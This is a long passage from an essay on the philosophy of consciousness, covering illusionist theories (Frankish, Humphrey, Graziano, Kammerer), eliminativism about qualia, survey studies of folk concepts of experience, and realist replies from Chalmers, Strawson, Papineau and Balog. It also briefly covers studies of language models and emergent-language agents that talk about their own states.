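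Frankish's proposal is close to Dennett's. In the interview he suggests that social creatures evolved to monitor their reactions to things because being able to tell others what an encounter was like is useful. This monitoring gives them only a rough sketch of a complicated pattern of reactions, and people mistake the sketch for a simple quality. Because the brain combines the sketch with information from the senses, the quality seems to belong to the object and yet to depend on the person. Frankish thinks the illusion may have no function of its own.

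The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks the illusion has an important function. According to his theory, as Marcinčinová describes it in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention* (2024), early animals reacted to stimulation in ways that evaluated it as good or bad for them. Over time these reactions moved inside the brain, where they formed feedback loops between sensory and motor regions. Activity in the loops outlasts the stimulus and settles into a stable, repeating pattern. An animal that monitors this pattern gets the impression of something otherworldly. Humphrey once compared the pattern to a wooden object that, from exactly one angle, looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions.

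On Humphrey's theory, the brain represents how the animal feels about what is happening to it in terms of properties that no brain process has. He thinks evolution favoured the effect because animals that delight in their own existence try harder to stay alive. He now rejects the word "illusion" because it suggests a mistake, and calls his view phenomenal surrealism.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano is more specific about what the brain misrepresents. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) describes Bob, who says that there is an apple in front of him and that he has a subjective experience of it. Bob can only report what his neurons encode, so his brain must contain information that represents him as having an experience. To find what that information is about, Graziano suggests looking for something that can physically affect neurons, roughly resembles experience as Bob describes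 it, and changes when Bob's reports change.

Attention passes all three tests. When Bob attends to the apple, its representation grows stronger and has more influence on the rest of his brain. People usually say they were unaware of a road sign they didn't attend to, though experimenters can sometimes separate attention from awareness. Graziano proposes that the brain builds a model of its own attention in order to control it, just as it builds a model of the arm in order to move it. The model leaves out neurons and synapses because those details don't help the brain control attention. It depicts Bob's mind as vividly grasping the apple without any physical mechanism, so Bob reports an inner essence that he doesn't have.

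Graziano prefers the word "caricature", and he doubts what he calls hard illusionism, the view that the model depicts nothing real. He thinks evolution is very unlikely to have built such a resource-intensive model of nothing. He differs only slightly from Frankish, who also thinks that introspection responds to something real, which he calls quasi-phenomenal properties, but misrepresents what those properties are like.

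### Why disbelief does not dispel it

The two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are equal but look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, and people who have measured them still see one as longer. Frankish expects the introspective illusion to persist in the same way, and the theories above suggest reasons. In Graziano's theory, the brain's model of attention runs automatically, and a person can't change it by thinking, any more than an amputee can think away a phantom limb. In Humphrey's theory, natural selection shaped the effect to be compelling. If Dennett is right, a baby will still look cute to someone who has read his explanation, because the urges and the expectation of them remain.

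François Kammerer argues in *The illusion of conscious experience* that this leaves out the hardest part. You may be quite certain that you have two hands and still easily imagine that you have none and are hallucinating them. But most people can't form any clear idea of not being in pain when it seems to them, in every way, that they are. Kammerer calls the task of explaining this difficulty the illusion meta-problem.

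We can easily imagine simple mistakes about experience. A blindfolded student who is told that a razor is about to cut him may judge for a moment that he is in pain when he only feels the cold of an icicle. But we can't imagine it seeming to someone in every way that he is in pain when he isn't.

Kammerer's solution is that people understand experience through an inborn theory of mind that works automatically and that they could not put into words. In this theory, things appear to people through inner states that resemble those things. When Julie sees a red rose, according to the theory, she is in whichever of her available inner states most resembles the presence of a red rose. If she is in that state when there is no rose, she is under an illusion, which is easy to understand on this theory.

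The same rule applies to Julie's experience. For it to appear to her that she is having an experience of a red rose, she must be in the inner state that most resembles that experience. Nothing resembles an experience more closely than the experience itself, so she must be having it. By the rules of the inborn theory, then, an experience can never merely appear to exist. Illusionism seems absurd to people because they use these rules to think about it.

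On Kammerer's account, the brain represents a person's perceptual states as making things appear by resembling those things, but no states do that. Learning the theory does not remove the illusion, because the inborn system that produces it cannot use what the person learns. Illusionists can still state their view consistently if they define "appear" in terms of belief, so that something appears true to a person who is momentarily disposed to believe it, even if knowledge does not remove that disposition.

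Kammerer presents this theory as a possible explanation and offers no direct evidence for it. It covers only perceptual experience. Kammerer also notes that it is neutral between illusionism and realism, because a realist could accept its whole account of how people think of experience and add that the experiences exist.

### How well the theories account for vividness

Someone with a burn seems to have more than a conviction that something hurts. The pain is intense, specific and hard to ignore. Kammerer explains the conviction well but barely explains the intensity, because the rule about resemblance applies as much to a faint smell of soap as to a burn.

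Graziano's theory better explains one part of vividness. A strong burn captures attention, and a model of attention would represent this. But the model represents the same process whether a person attends to a burn or to a trumpet, so the difference between how the burn feels and how the trumpet sounds must come from elsewhere, presumably from the models the senses supply.

Dennett and Frankish can say more about these differences because they consider all of a person's reactions. A burn provokes withdrawal, alarm and a wish for it to stop, and a sketch combining these would differ greatly from a sketch of the reactions to a trumpet. The case of Mr Clapgras makes it plausible that changing people's reactions to colours would change how colours strike them. It is less clear that removing those reactions would leave nothing of the look of red.

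Humphrey's account centres on vividness. He studied H.D., a woman blind from childhood who had eye surgery in her twenties. Her visual cortex no longer worked, but she came to recognise objects and find her way by sight. She still insisted that she was blind, and she became depressed. Humphrey concludes that the surgery restored her perception of objects but not the sensation that makes seeing worth having. The case is good evidence that people care about something beyond the use of their eyes. It doesn't show whether H.D. lacked a felt quality or the illusion of one, and a realist would say she lacked a felt quality. It also doesn't test the claim that delight in sensation helped animals survive.

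The theories are more compatible than their different labels suggest, since a brain could model its attention, sketch its reactions and think about both using the concepts Kammerer describes. But nobody has worked out a combined account in enough detail to predict which brain states would seem felt and how strongly.

### Could a system come up with the idea by itself?

If the illusion arises from the way a system represents itself, a machine built on the same plan should come to talk about experience without having heard of it. Graziano remarks that Bob could just as well be an artificial neural network. Current language models cannot settle the question, because they learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from three families gave such descriptions when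 prompted to focus on their own processing, and that newer and larger models generally did so more often. Prompts that raised consciousness directly tended to produce denials, probably because developers had trained the models to disclaim it, and the descriptions could also come from training.

*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) discusses a proposal attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, to train a model on data that never mentions consciousness and see whether something like it emerges. Šekrst expects such a model not to discuss consciousness. But besides the word itself, the data would have to omit perception, thinking, understanding and every other reference to a point of view, and what was left would hardly be human knowledge.

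Another approach starts without human language. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of simple agents to cooperate by exchanging a handful of initially meaningless symbols, none of which stood for "I". Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's, and the agents learned to send messages about their own states. When the environment echoed their messages back, they also learned to detect when an echo differed from the message they had meant to send. Wu and Xiao suspend judgement on whether the agents feel anything. The agents monitor themselves in a minimal way, but none of their messages resembles a claim to have an indescribable inner quality.

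Wu and Xiao took their inspiration from the philosopher Todd Moody, who argued that a civilisation of zombies would never invent the concept of consciousness because it would have nothing to refer to. Illusionists can reply that people invented ghosts, which don't exist. Illusionist theories also make different predictions, which could be tested. Graziano's predicts that agents would need a model of their own attention to talk about consciousness, and Dennett's suggests that pressure to explain themselves to one another would matter. Experimenters could add and remove these features and see whether the talk starts and stops. A positive result would identify the mechanism that produces the talk. It would not refute realists who think that any system with the right organisation has experiences, because they would say the agents were telling the truth.

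### Causes with nothing left over

When the person at the stove says "that hurts", an illusionist traces the words to a brain state that registers damage, prepares the body to avoid more of it, and comes with a simplified representation of itself as hurting. The state and the representation are both physical, and both have effects. Frankish adds that even the illusory quality has influence, as a story does. Sherlock Holmes doesn't exist, but representations of him have sent tourists to Baker Street.

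Illusionists add no separate feeling of pain to this chain, so they need no law linking such a feeling to damage and avoid the puzzle that Cutter and Crummett raise for epiphenomenalists. If Humphrey is right, an injury seems bad because the brain's response to it is already an evaluation, and natural selection can act on that response.

Illusionists and epiphenomenalists also disagree about what a friend learns when someone says "that hurts." Epiphenomenalists think the statement is true, though the hurt did not help cause it. Frankish thinks the state the words are about does cause them, but that they misdescribe it.

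## The proposal to drop the concept altogether

If talk of felt qualities misdescribes brain states, as Frankish thinks, it may seem sensible to give it up. In *Eliminativism about consciousness*, Irvine and Sprevak (2018) distinguish two things this could mean. Entity eliminativists deny that a thing exists, while discourse eliminativists want scientists to stop using a word or concept, whether or not it refers to anything.

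People can hold either view without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but thought physicists should keep talking about them because it helped with making predictions. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but he thought they had no place in explaining behaviour.

The two views also need different arguments. Someone who denies that qualia exist has to agree with believers on what qualia would be like and then show that nothing fits that description. Someone who wants scientists to drop the word has to show that it does harm and offer a better concept, because scientists rarely abandon a way of working without a replacement.

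### Who wants to drop what

Illusionists are entity eliminativists about felt qualities but need not object to the word. Irvine and Sprevak point out that a psychologist studying children's dreams can talk about unicorns without believing in them.

Georges Rey also doubts that consciousness exists in the strong sense of the word. As *Not Disillusioned* describes his view, the weak sense of "conscious" covers attention and awareness of one's own states, while the strong sense requires something more than computation, which nobody can specify or test for. People are as sure that others have this extra thing as that they do themselves, though they can't introspect anyone else, so Rey suspects that they apply the concept partly in response to behaviour. He compares "conscious" in this sense to "the sky". Both are useful in everyday talk, but neither seems to pick out anything well defined for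 scientists to study.

Paul and Patricia Churchland are probably the best-known eliminativists, but they have mainly attacked beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* uses the term "eliminative materialism" for the denial that specific types of mental states exist. In outline, the argument against beliefs is that if they existed, they would have to be as everyday psychology describes them, and everyday psychology is false.

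In 1996 Patricia Churchland made a more modest point about qualia. Everyone agrees that it hurts when a brick falls on a bare foot, but it is much less clear whether knowing the position of one's limbs, or which way is up, has any feel. She warned that people who think only about the clear cases will assume that the whole class is well defined. This is a reason to be careful with the concept, but a blurred boundary does not make the clear cases unreal, just as the lack of an exact line between hills and mountains does not mean that there are no mountains.

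In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, wanted to replace the word "consciousness" without denying that consciousness exists. For humans, he suggested a term such as "globally available" to describe information that reaches the brain's systems for high-level thought, speech, action and memory. From 2015 he leaned towards giving up the word entirely, and he described people's certainty that they have a special inner consciousness as a bug in the brain.

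### Dennett's wine and Lara's surgery

Dennett made the best-known case against qualia in 1988. He argued that nothing fits the description of qualia in roughly the narrow sense that Tye distinguishes. If someone comes to enjoy strong red wine with age, the wine may now taste different to them, or it may taste the same and they may have come to like that taste. Dennett thought that people could not tell which by introspection, though they should be able to if they knew their qualia directly.

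Many defenders of qualia reply that they believe in qualia only in the broad sense. Irvine and Sprevak therefore construct a version of the argument that doesn't rely on Dennett's description. In their example, Lara wakes from brain surgery and finds that blue things look yellow. The surgery may have changed her qualia, or it may have changed only her memories of how things used to look. She can't tell which by introspection. Brain scans would help only if she knew whether qualia arise before or after the brain consults memory, and she could learn that only from the same introspective reports that are in doubt. According to the argument, if nobody can detect which quale a person has, we have no reason to believe in qualia.

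Irvine and Sprevak identify a weakness in their own argument. Someone looking at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell the three colours apart at once, without relying on memory. Lara's case may show that people can't know how today's experience compares with yesterday's, but it doesn't show that they know nothing about their current experience.

### Irvine's case for changing the scientific vocabulary

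Irvine's own argument is about laboratory practice. To find out whether someone consciously saw a shape, an experimenter can flash it very briefly and make the person choose between "square" and "circle". This measure is stable and largely free of bias, but by this measure people often count as having seen things they deny seeing. The experimenter can instead ask people what they saw or how confident they are. Their answers better match what people ordinarily mean by being conscious of something, but they vary with how the experimenter asks.

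The choice of measure also affects which brain activity researchers identify with consciousness. Some measures point to early sensory processing and others to later activity connected with attention. Irvine argues that researchers can choose between the measures only by stipulation, so they should name what they measured, such as forced-choice performance or confidence, rather than call it "consciousness".

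Irvine's argument from conflicting measures is compatible with the reality of felt qualities. It is also less decisive than it looks, because measures of real things often conflict at first. Early thermometers disagreed, but physicists kept the concept of temperature and worked out which instruments to trust. Irvine must also claim that no theory of consciousness will ever establish which of the conflicting measures to trust.

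### Mandik's circle of words

Pete Mandik thinks the word "phenomenal" has too little content to be used even in a denial. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) accepts talk of experience and consciousness when these words have a functional meaning. He objects to a few technical terms that philosophers explain only in terms of one another.

One explanation of "phenomenal" is that phenomenal properties are "qualitative". This can't just mean that they are qualities, since all properties are. Another is that they are "feely", but in ordinary English people feel warmth and texture, not the difference between seeing blue and seeing green. "What it is like" is an ordinary phrase, and pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love. But Mandik has found "there is something it is like" only in philosophy of mind, and he doubts that the singers are attributing a peculiar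 kind of property to their love.

Realists can escape the circle by asking people to look inward and saying that they mean properties like *that*. Illusionists can't do this, because they think there are no such properties to point to. They could say they mean whatever realists mean, but realists have no agreed definition and may not all mean the same thing.

Mandik therefore challenges Frankish to say what the illusion is an illusion of. He distinguishes this from the problem of how a representation gets its content. Explaining how a mental representation comes to be about cows is different from saying whether it is about cows or horses. Until someone says what "phenomenal" represents, Mandik recommends qualia quietism, and he answers "No comment" when asked whether qualia exist.

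Frankish replies that people learn the concept through what he calls the phenomenality language game. They think about how pain feels or coffee smells, wonder where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, and hear that science has shown that colours are in the mind. They also pick up theoretical claims, such as that these qualities are private and impossible to describe. Frankish thinks the resulting concept may not be fully coherent but still has content. He adds that illusionists can point inward too, as long as they take what they are pointing at to exist only in the mind's representation of itself.

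An incoherent concept can have content. People know that there are no square circles because they understand "square" and "circle", and Frankish can similarly use "private" and "indescribable" to say what he is denying. But Mandik notes that hardly any believer in phenomenal consciousness would accept that being phenomenal is just having such traits. Frankish doubts that anything remains of the concept without them. He and Mandik are therefore close to agreement about the thinner notion of a bare feel, and Frankish says that some of their difference is one of emphasis.

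He also thinks quietism is poor therapy. People slide easily into dualist ways of thinking, and he compares telling them not to talk about qualia to a Bob Newhart sketch in which a psychiatrist's only advice is "Stop it!"

### Whether enough people share the appearance

Mandik also objects to the word "illusion". An illusion, he argues, needs a stimulus or scenario that reliably misleads people. If George wrongly thinks his keys are in his briefcase, he has a false belief but is not under an illusion. The Müller-Lyer lines do reliably mislead people, and so does the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

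Mandik does not think introspection has a comparable effect. When he sees something green, his experience does not seem to break any law of nature. He suspects that only people trained in philosophy come to think of experience as anomalous or magical. Frankish answers that the Monty Hall problem also works only on people who already have some grasp of probability. He thinks most people learn the phenomenality language game easily and, after a little reflection, reliably conclude that there is a hard problem.

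Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, reasoned that if felt experience is obvious to everyone, people without philosophical training should group mental states roughly as philosophers do. Their first experiment had 603 participants, 372 of whom had studied philosophy. Each read about either an undergraduate or a simple robot. The agent either picked out a red box from boxes of other colours, or got an electric shock from a red box and would not touch it again. Participants then rated whether the agent saw red, or felt pain, from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes).

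| Average rating | Philosophers | Non-philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate saw red | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| Undergraduate felt pain | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| Robot saw red | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| Robot felt pain | 2.02 | 2.54 |

Philosophers tended to say that the robot neither saw red nor felt pain, while other people said that it saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. If they are right, it is hard to see how most people could be under an illusion about phenomenal consciousness.

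One objection is that people who say the robot saw red may mean only that it detected red. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols gave participants a list of statements to choose from, including that the agent "detected", "located" or "identified" the colour or the box. Given these options, 7 of 25 chose "saw green" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 for the human.

Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, found it suspicious that so few people thought a normal student who had picked out a green box had seen green. When he repeated the experiment with 90 people, 42% said the robot saw blue and 67.5% said the human did. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half said the robot did.

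This weakens the evidence for the objection but does not remove the ambiguity. Sytsma himself thinks that people use "see" and "detect" almost interchangeably in this context. If they do, their answers about the robot reveal little about whether they recognise a felt look of red.

Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the research across cultures. They also asked whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain", and the pattern was the same. But Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, argues that none of these studies is a valid test. The concept covers sights, sounds, smells, emotions and more, so researchers would have to check whether people treat the whole range alike, and treat it differently from mental states that have no feel. Researchers also haven't shown which everyday phrases direct people's attention to how a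 state feels. Wyrwa regards the question as open, and the robot studies do seem too narrow to settle it.

Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked people more directly whether brain activity accounts for pain. He gave 58 participants a text linking pain to activity in a brain region and another linking water to H2O. About 80% agreed that the brain activity fully explains pain, and about as many agreed that the feeling of pain is the same thing as that activity. They were no more reluctant to agree about pain than about water. A follow-up with 64 people, some of whom read no scientific background, gave similar percentages for pain, though agreement was somewhat higher for water.

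Díaz then rewrote the text to stress that pain is subjective and that its relation to the brain is controversial. Among 60 new participants, agreement fell to 47% for the explanatory claim and 57% for the identity claim. Díaz and two coders classed the reasons given by 15 dissenters, a quarter of the sample, as expressing the idea that pain is something more than brain activity. The same number gave reasons to do with the state of the science, such as how little anyone knows about the brain. These counts are rough, because the coders agreed only weakly with Díaz.

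In the last study, of 119 people, those who rated the science in the text as good or complete were less likely to see a problem about consciousness. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that doubts about the science produce people's sense of a problem, and that this suggests there is no hard problem. The causation could run the other way, because someone who is sure that pain is more than brain activity may well think poorly of research that seems to identify the two. Díaz tried to rule this out by measuring how much participants attend to their inner lives, but the questions were about things such as the value of being in touch with one's emotions. The answers are weak evidence of whether someone has noticed the felt side of pain.

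On the narrower question of how many people find experience mysterious, these results favour Mandik, and Frankish's "reliably" is too strong. Perhaps a quarter of people say that pain is mysterious after reading a short text that invites them to find it so, far fewer than the Monty Hall problem misleads. Even among philosophers, who have used the vocabulary of the debate for years, the PhilPapers survey found a sizeable minority who deny that there is a hard problem.

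His theory can survive this, though, because he uses "illusion" for two things. One is the judgement that people have magical inner qualities, and surveys can test whether people make it. The other is the simplified picture that the brain constantly produces of its own activity. Someone could have that picture without being puzzled by it. Frankish concedes that "caricature" might be a better word for it.

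### The comparison with life

Many people who want to retire the concept of consciousness compare it to *élan vital*, the special force that some thinkers once believed living things must contain. Biologists have since explained life without it, and Tomasik writes that one could now say that *élan vital* is just the set of properties that define life, that it does not exist, or that everything has a trace of it. He thinks these options differ only in words and imagery, and that the same is true of the parallel options for consciousness.

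Whether viruses are alive can become a question of wording. A virus carries genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and can reproduce only inside a cell. Biologists who know all this may still disagree, but they do not expect to discover another fact that will settle the question. Tomasik takes the same view of whether insects feel pain. He thinks there is no yes-or-no answer, and that researchers should describe how insects behave and what their nervous systems do.

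The comparison with vitalism holds only if a complete description of an insect's nervous system would settle whether injury hurts it. Chalmers denies that it would. In his 1995 paper he argued that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce. They proposed a vital spirit to explain these abilities, so it became redundant once biologists explained them in other ways. Experience, he argued, is itself one of the things that need explaining, and nobody proposed it to explain something else. On his view, two people could agree about every nerve in the insect and still disagree about whether it suffers, and one of them would be wrong.

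Defenders of the comparison can reply that this is easier to say in hindsight. Before biochemistry, it may have seemed just as obvious that no arrangement of dead matter could be alive, whatever it did. Illusionists can add that only people's conviction that they have felt qualities needs explaining, but then the comparison presupposes illusionism and can't be used to prove it.

The comparison with vitalism supports Tomasik better than it supports Mandik. Vitalists could say what *élan vital* was supposed to do, so biologists could find out that they did not need it. If "phenomenal" has as little content as Mandik thinks, no discovery about the brain could make phenomenal properties redundant in the same way.

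## The case for keeping qualia

Mandik doubts that the word "phenomenal" means anything definite. Defenders of qualia think everyone knows what it means from their own experience. When people ask the philosopher Ned Block what qualia are, he gives the answer Louis Armstrong supposedly gave about jazz, that if you have to ask, you will never know. Galen Strawson recounts this in *The Consciousness Deniers*, a 2018 essay for The New York Review of Books.

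Some defenders of qualia think no further argument is needed, because nothing could be more certain than that pain hurts. Others think they must also explain how the feeling of pain can affect a body whose movements all seem to have physical causes. Some of them identify the feeling with brain activity, and others revise the usual picture of the physical world.

### The argument that pain is obvious

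Chalmers (2018) argues in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism were true, nobody would. He modelled the argument on one by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there are things outside the mind. Chalmers thinks illusionism is false but not self-contradictory, since an illusionist can treat an illusion as a false judgement that has no feel of its own.

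Some illusionists deny that their view implies that nobody is in pain. Schwarz (2019) argues in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* that the special properties of experience are illusory but that people are right when they judge that someone feels pain. Frankish also says that people's lives are full of pains. Chalmers grants that "feel pain" could have a weak sense that covers only what pain does. But he says that what people find obvious about their pain is that it hurts, and illusionists have to deny this. He thinks they should openly say that nobody feels pain, as Dennett did in a 1978 paper. On this view, the brain registers damage, evaluates it negatively and prepares to act, all without any feeling.

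Chalmers insists on this because admitting that the hurt exists is enough to raise the hard problem. Someone who believes that the hurt is neither private nor indescribable, and even that it is physical, still has to explain why certain brain processes come with it. Illusionists can get rid of the problem only by denying that the hurt exists.

Chalmers imagines the argument continuing. The illusionist complains that the realist has assumed what is in dispute. The realist answers that pain was obvious before anyone had a theory, and is more obvious than any premise that leads to illusionism. The illusionist agrees that it is obvious but says that obvious things can be false, and that illusionism predicts this conviction. The realist accepts the prediction but replies that the evidence is the pain, not the conviction. They end up arguing over the word "this". The realist says that if illusionism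 were true, being me would be nothing like *this*. The illusionist answers that if "this" is how being you seems, then being you is nothing like it. Chalmers admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side and that the realist is reduced to "foot-stamping", but he thinks the realist is right.

Strawson calls the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made. He admits that his reply begs the question, but he thinks this is sometimes the right thing to do. Someone who proposed that consciousness is really just pizza would not strictly be denying that consciousness exists, since pizza exists. The only answer is that we know what experience is like and it isn't pizza, which assumes what the pizza theorist disputes. Strawson thinks we can give the same answer to anyone who says that experience is just behaviour.

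The example shows that a reply can beg the question and still be reasonable. But a pizza theorist has no explanation for why everyone else disagrees, whereas illusionists have several detailed proposals for why people would be convinced that felt qualities exist when they don't.

Dennett replied in a letter that consciousness exists but isn't what most people think it is. He argued that people with cancer know how their illness seems to them but gain no insight from this into its essential nature, and he saw no reason why having an experience should be different. Strawson answered with a line from Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*, "We're all zombies", and added that Dennett's footnote called it dishonest to quote the line out of context. He concluded that when Dennett said consciousness exists, he meant something that a zombie would have too. This seems a fair reading, except that Dennett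 did not think a zombie would lack anything. The two used the word "consciousness" for different things, and they also disagreed about whether the thing Strawson meant by it exists.

Daniel Stoljar defends Chalmers's argument against the charge of begging the question. According to *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024), Stoljar thinks a person can know that they are in pain without inferring it from anything else, just as Moore knew that he had hands, so they need not first assume that illusionism is false.

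Kammerer replies in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that the claim about pain is not well enough supported. On his view, common sense can defeat a philosophical doctrine such as scepticism about the external world, but it can't defeat science. For example, the Sun looks about the same size as the Moon, but that is no reason to reject astronomy. Because illusionism rests partly on science, realists must be more certain that pain exists than Moore was that he had hands.

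If realists claim to be especially certain of their experiences, illusionists can offer to explain that extra certainty away. Realists may then say that they are certain of their certainty, and illusionists can try to explain that away too. Kammerer thinks that after enough of these exchanges the realists' claim will no longer be obvious to anyone. Realists will then have to rely on a disputed theory, such as the view that people know their experiences by acquaintance, which may already imply that illusionism is false.

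*Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* reasonably objects that illusionism is not much like relativity. Einstein made specific predictions that others confirmed, and illusionists have nothing comparable, so it is not clear that realists need extraordinary certainty. The paper also questions whether phenomenal consciousness is part of common sense. Common sense certainly includes the belief that burns hurt, but the surveys by Sytsma and Díaz leave open whether ordinary people mean by this what Chalmers means.

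Realists and illusionists both expect people to find their pain obvious, so the fact that people do favours neither side. To break the stalemate, realists would have to show that people have some access to their pain beyond the convictions their brains produce.

In *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, Philip Goff points out that realists need not claim to be infallible. Someone who sees a table has good reason to believe in it, though they might be dreaming, and someone who notices a pain has good reason to believe in the pain. Illusionists ask people to give up this belief before they have finished explaining it. According to Chalmers, they still need to show how a mind without felt qualities could be like ours, though he admits that realists have work left as well. Until illusionists succeed, it is reasonable to go on believing that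 burns hurt. The argument supports only this conclusion, which a physicalist can accept.

### Two ways of thinking about one pain

Physicalist realists think the pain of a burn is brain activity, so for them experience is not a passive observer. In *Theories of Consciousness*, Papineau argues that feelings plainly influence what people do, and could do so only if they were physical states. But physicalist realists still have to explain why the pain seems so unlike anything in the brain.

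The usual answer, which the philosopher Brian Loar first proposed, is now called the phenomenal concept strategy. On this view, the gap lies in people's concepts rather than in the world. Judy Garland was born Frances Gumm, and someone could know both names without realising that they belonged to the same woman. Papineau thinks people similarly have two ways of thinking about pain. They can think about a dentist's drill hitting a nerve in terms of nerve signals, brain activity and an involuntary flinch, or in terms of how it would feel. He calls concepts of the second sort phenomenal concepts.

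In her black-and-white room, Mary knows everything scientists could tell her about the brain state of people who are seeing red, but she cannot imagine the experience or recognise it when it occurs. Papineau suggests that imagining an experience may require the brain to reactivate some of the parts that were active in the original, and that recognising one may require a stored template to compare it with. Mary's brain has never been in that state, so it has no such activity to repeat and no template.

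Then Mary sees a rose, her brain goes into R, and R leaves a lasting trace. She can now imagine the experience and think, "Jim will have one of *these* in a minute." In her room she could have thought, "Jim will be in R in a minute." Both thoughts are about the same state of Jim's brain, and the same fact makes them true. Mary has gained a thought she could not have had in her room, but it isn't about any property that her books left out. Papineau concludes that Jackson was wrong to infer a new kind of property from a new kind of concept.

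Papineau explains zombies in a similar way. Anyone who has the concepts of pain, C-fibre firing and negation can combine them into the thought of C-fibres firing without pain. Imagining a zombie involves nothing more than this. Papineau says that the thought corresponds to no real possibility, and that not even God could make a zombie.

This explains why people can think the thought, but not why it remains tempting. Someone who learns that Garland was Gumm stops being puzzled, whereas many people who believe that pain is brain activity go on feeling that it can't be. Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, tries to explain this from the way phenomenal concepts are built. When a person attends to a pain and thinks about it, the pain is itself part of the thought, and this is part of what makes the thought about that pain. (A patient who tells the dentist "I'm not in pain" is using an indirect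 concept, which contains no pain.)

In Levine's example, the concept of heat describes what heat does, so a physical account can explain heat by identifying what does those things. A concept that presents pain by containing it includes no information about what pain does or is made of, so an account of neurons can't explain pain in the same way. On Balog's view, people would therefore be puzzled about how pain fits into the brain whether or not it is a brain process.

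Chalmers objects to the whole strategy, and Balog (2023) sets out and answers his objection in *The Abolition of Phenomena*. Either we can conceive of someone physically identical to you who lacks these special concepts, or we can't. If we can, the physical facts don't explain the concepts. If we can't, then zombies have the concepts too, so the concepts can't explain how our situation differs from theirs.

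Balog replies that whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate without the concepts depends on how we describe them. If we describe them as neural mechanisms, any physical duplicate must have them. If we describe them as thoughts that contain a felt pain, we can conceive of a duplicate without them, for the same reason that we can conceive of a zombie. The gap therefore reappears when we think about the concepts, as a defender of the strategy should expect. Balog admits that this reply relies on the assumption that some conceivable things are impossible, and says that Chalmers's objection relies on the opposite one. Balog considers the result a stalemate between physicalists and dualists.

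That seems right. The strategy shows that physicalists can accept the explanatory gap, but it gives no one a reason to become a physicalist. That reason has to come from Papineau's causal argument and the evidence for Closure. Chalmers is not persuaded, and has long said that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist.

### Balog's argument that illusionism refutes itself

Balog does not think the contest with illusionism is a draw. If a person's thought about a pain contains the pain, the thought cannot occur without it. In the first person, the illusionist would have to claim "I am aware of this pain, but it doesn't exist". Saying "what appears to be this pain" instead doesn't help, because the speaker still picks out an experience by having it. Balog thinks there is no difference between appearance and reality for experiences. Goff expresses the same idea when he says that "all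 there is to a feeling is how it feels" (quoted in Shabasson 2024, *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*).

Balog compares certainty about being in pain with certainty about what one is thinking. Someone who reflects on the thought that new intelligent species might evolve can't be wrong about having that thought, and knows for certain that it isn't about maple syrup. Balog argues that reasoning would break down if people could be mistaken even about this. An illusionist who accepts certainty about thoughts but rejects it about pains has to explain the difference.

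This argument depends on the claim that thoughts about pain contain pain. Balog thinks that anyone who can form such thoughts knows this, but illusionists will say that it is part of the illusion. Balog challenges them to explain how such an illusion could arise, and Kammerer's account of an inborn theory of mind is an attempt to do so. If people think about experience by the rules he describes, it would seem to them that thinking about a pain requires the pain, even if there were no pain. As long as his account is coherent, Balog's argument does not rule out illusionism a priori (without looking at evidence).

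Balog also asks how people could form concepts of qualities that nothing has. People who have never seen a unicorn can build the concept from those of a horse and a horn, but the concept of how a burn feels doesn't seem to have parts. Balog concludes that illusionists must either accept as a miracle that simple concepts refer to a rich range of non-existent qualities, or treat those concepts as "mental junk" that refers to nothing. Frankish has suggested that a concept gets its content from its links to other mental states and to behaviour, which Balog dismisses as hand-waving.

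Dennett's example of cuteness may help the illusionist. If he is right, people represent babies as having a simple quality that nothing has. Balog could reply that people understand cuteness through the way babies make them feel. So the example is persuasive only to someone who already thinks feelings can be explained in the same way.

Frankish demands that physicalist realists say what a felt quality is, beyond whatever causes the impression of one. Phenomenal concepts do not meet this demand, because an illusionist can accept everything Papineau says about how Mary comes to imagine and recognise R. To keep qualia, the physicalist needs Mary's new concept to be a concept of a feel and to be true of R, and then has to say what it is for a brain state to have a feel.

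Balog imagines yogis who can think about some of their brain states directly, while they are in them, so that each state is part of the thought about it. The states have no feel. The yogis would know that they were in some state, but would not be tempted to call it mysterious or non-physical. Balog uses them to argue that illusionists can't explain people's puzzlement about experience without mentioning experience. But the example also shows that thoughts that contain their objects do not produce the puzzlement by themselves. The puzzlement arises because pain has a feel, which the phenomenal concept strategy takes for granted. Balog accepts this, since the strategy was meant to explain why there is an explanatory gap, not to close it.

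### Felt qualities as the inner nature of brain states

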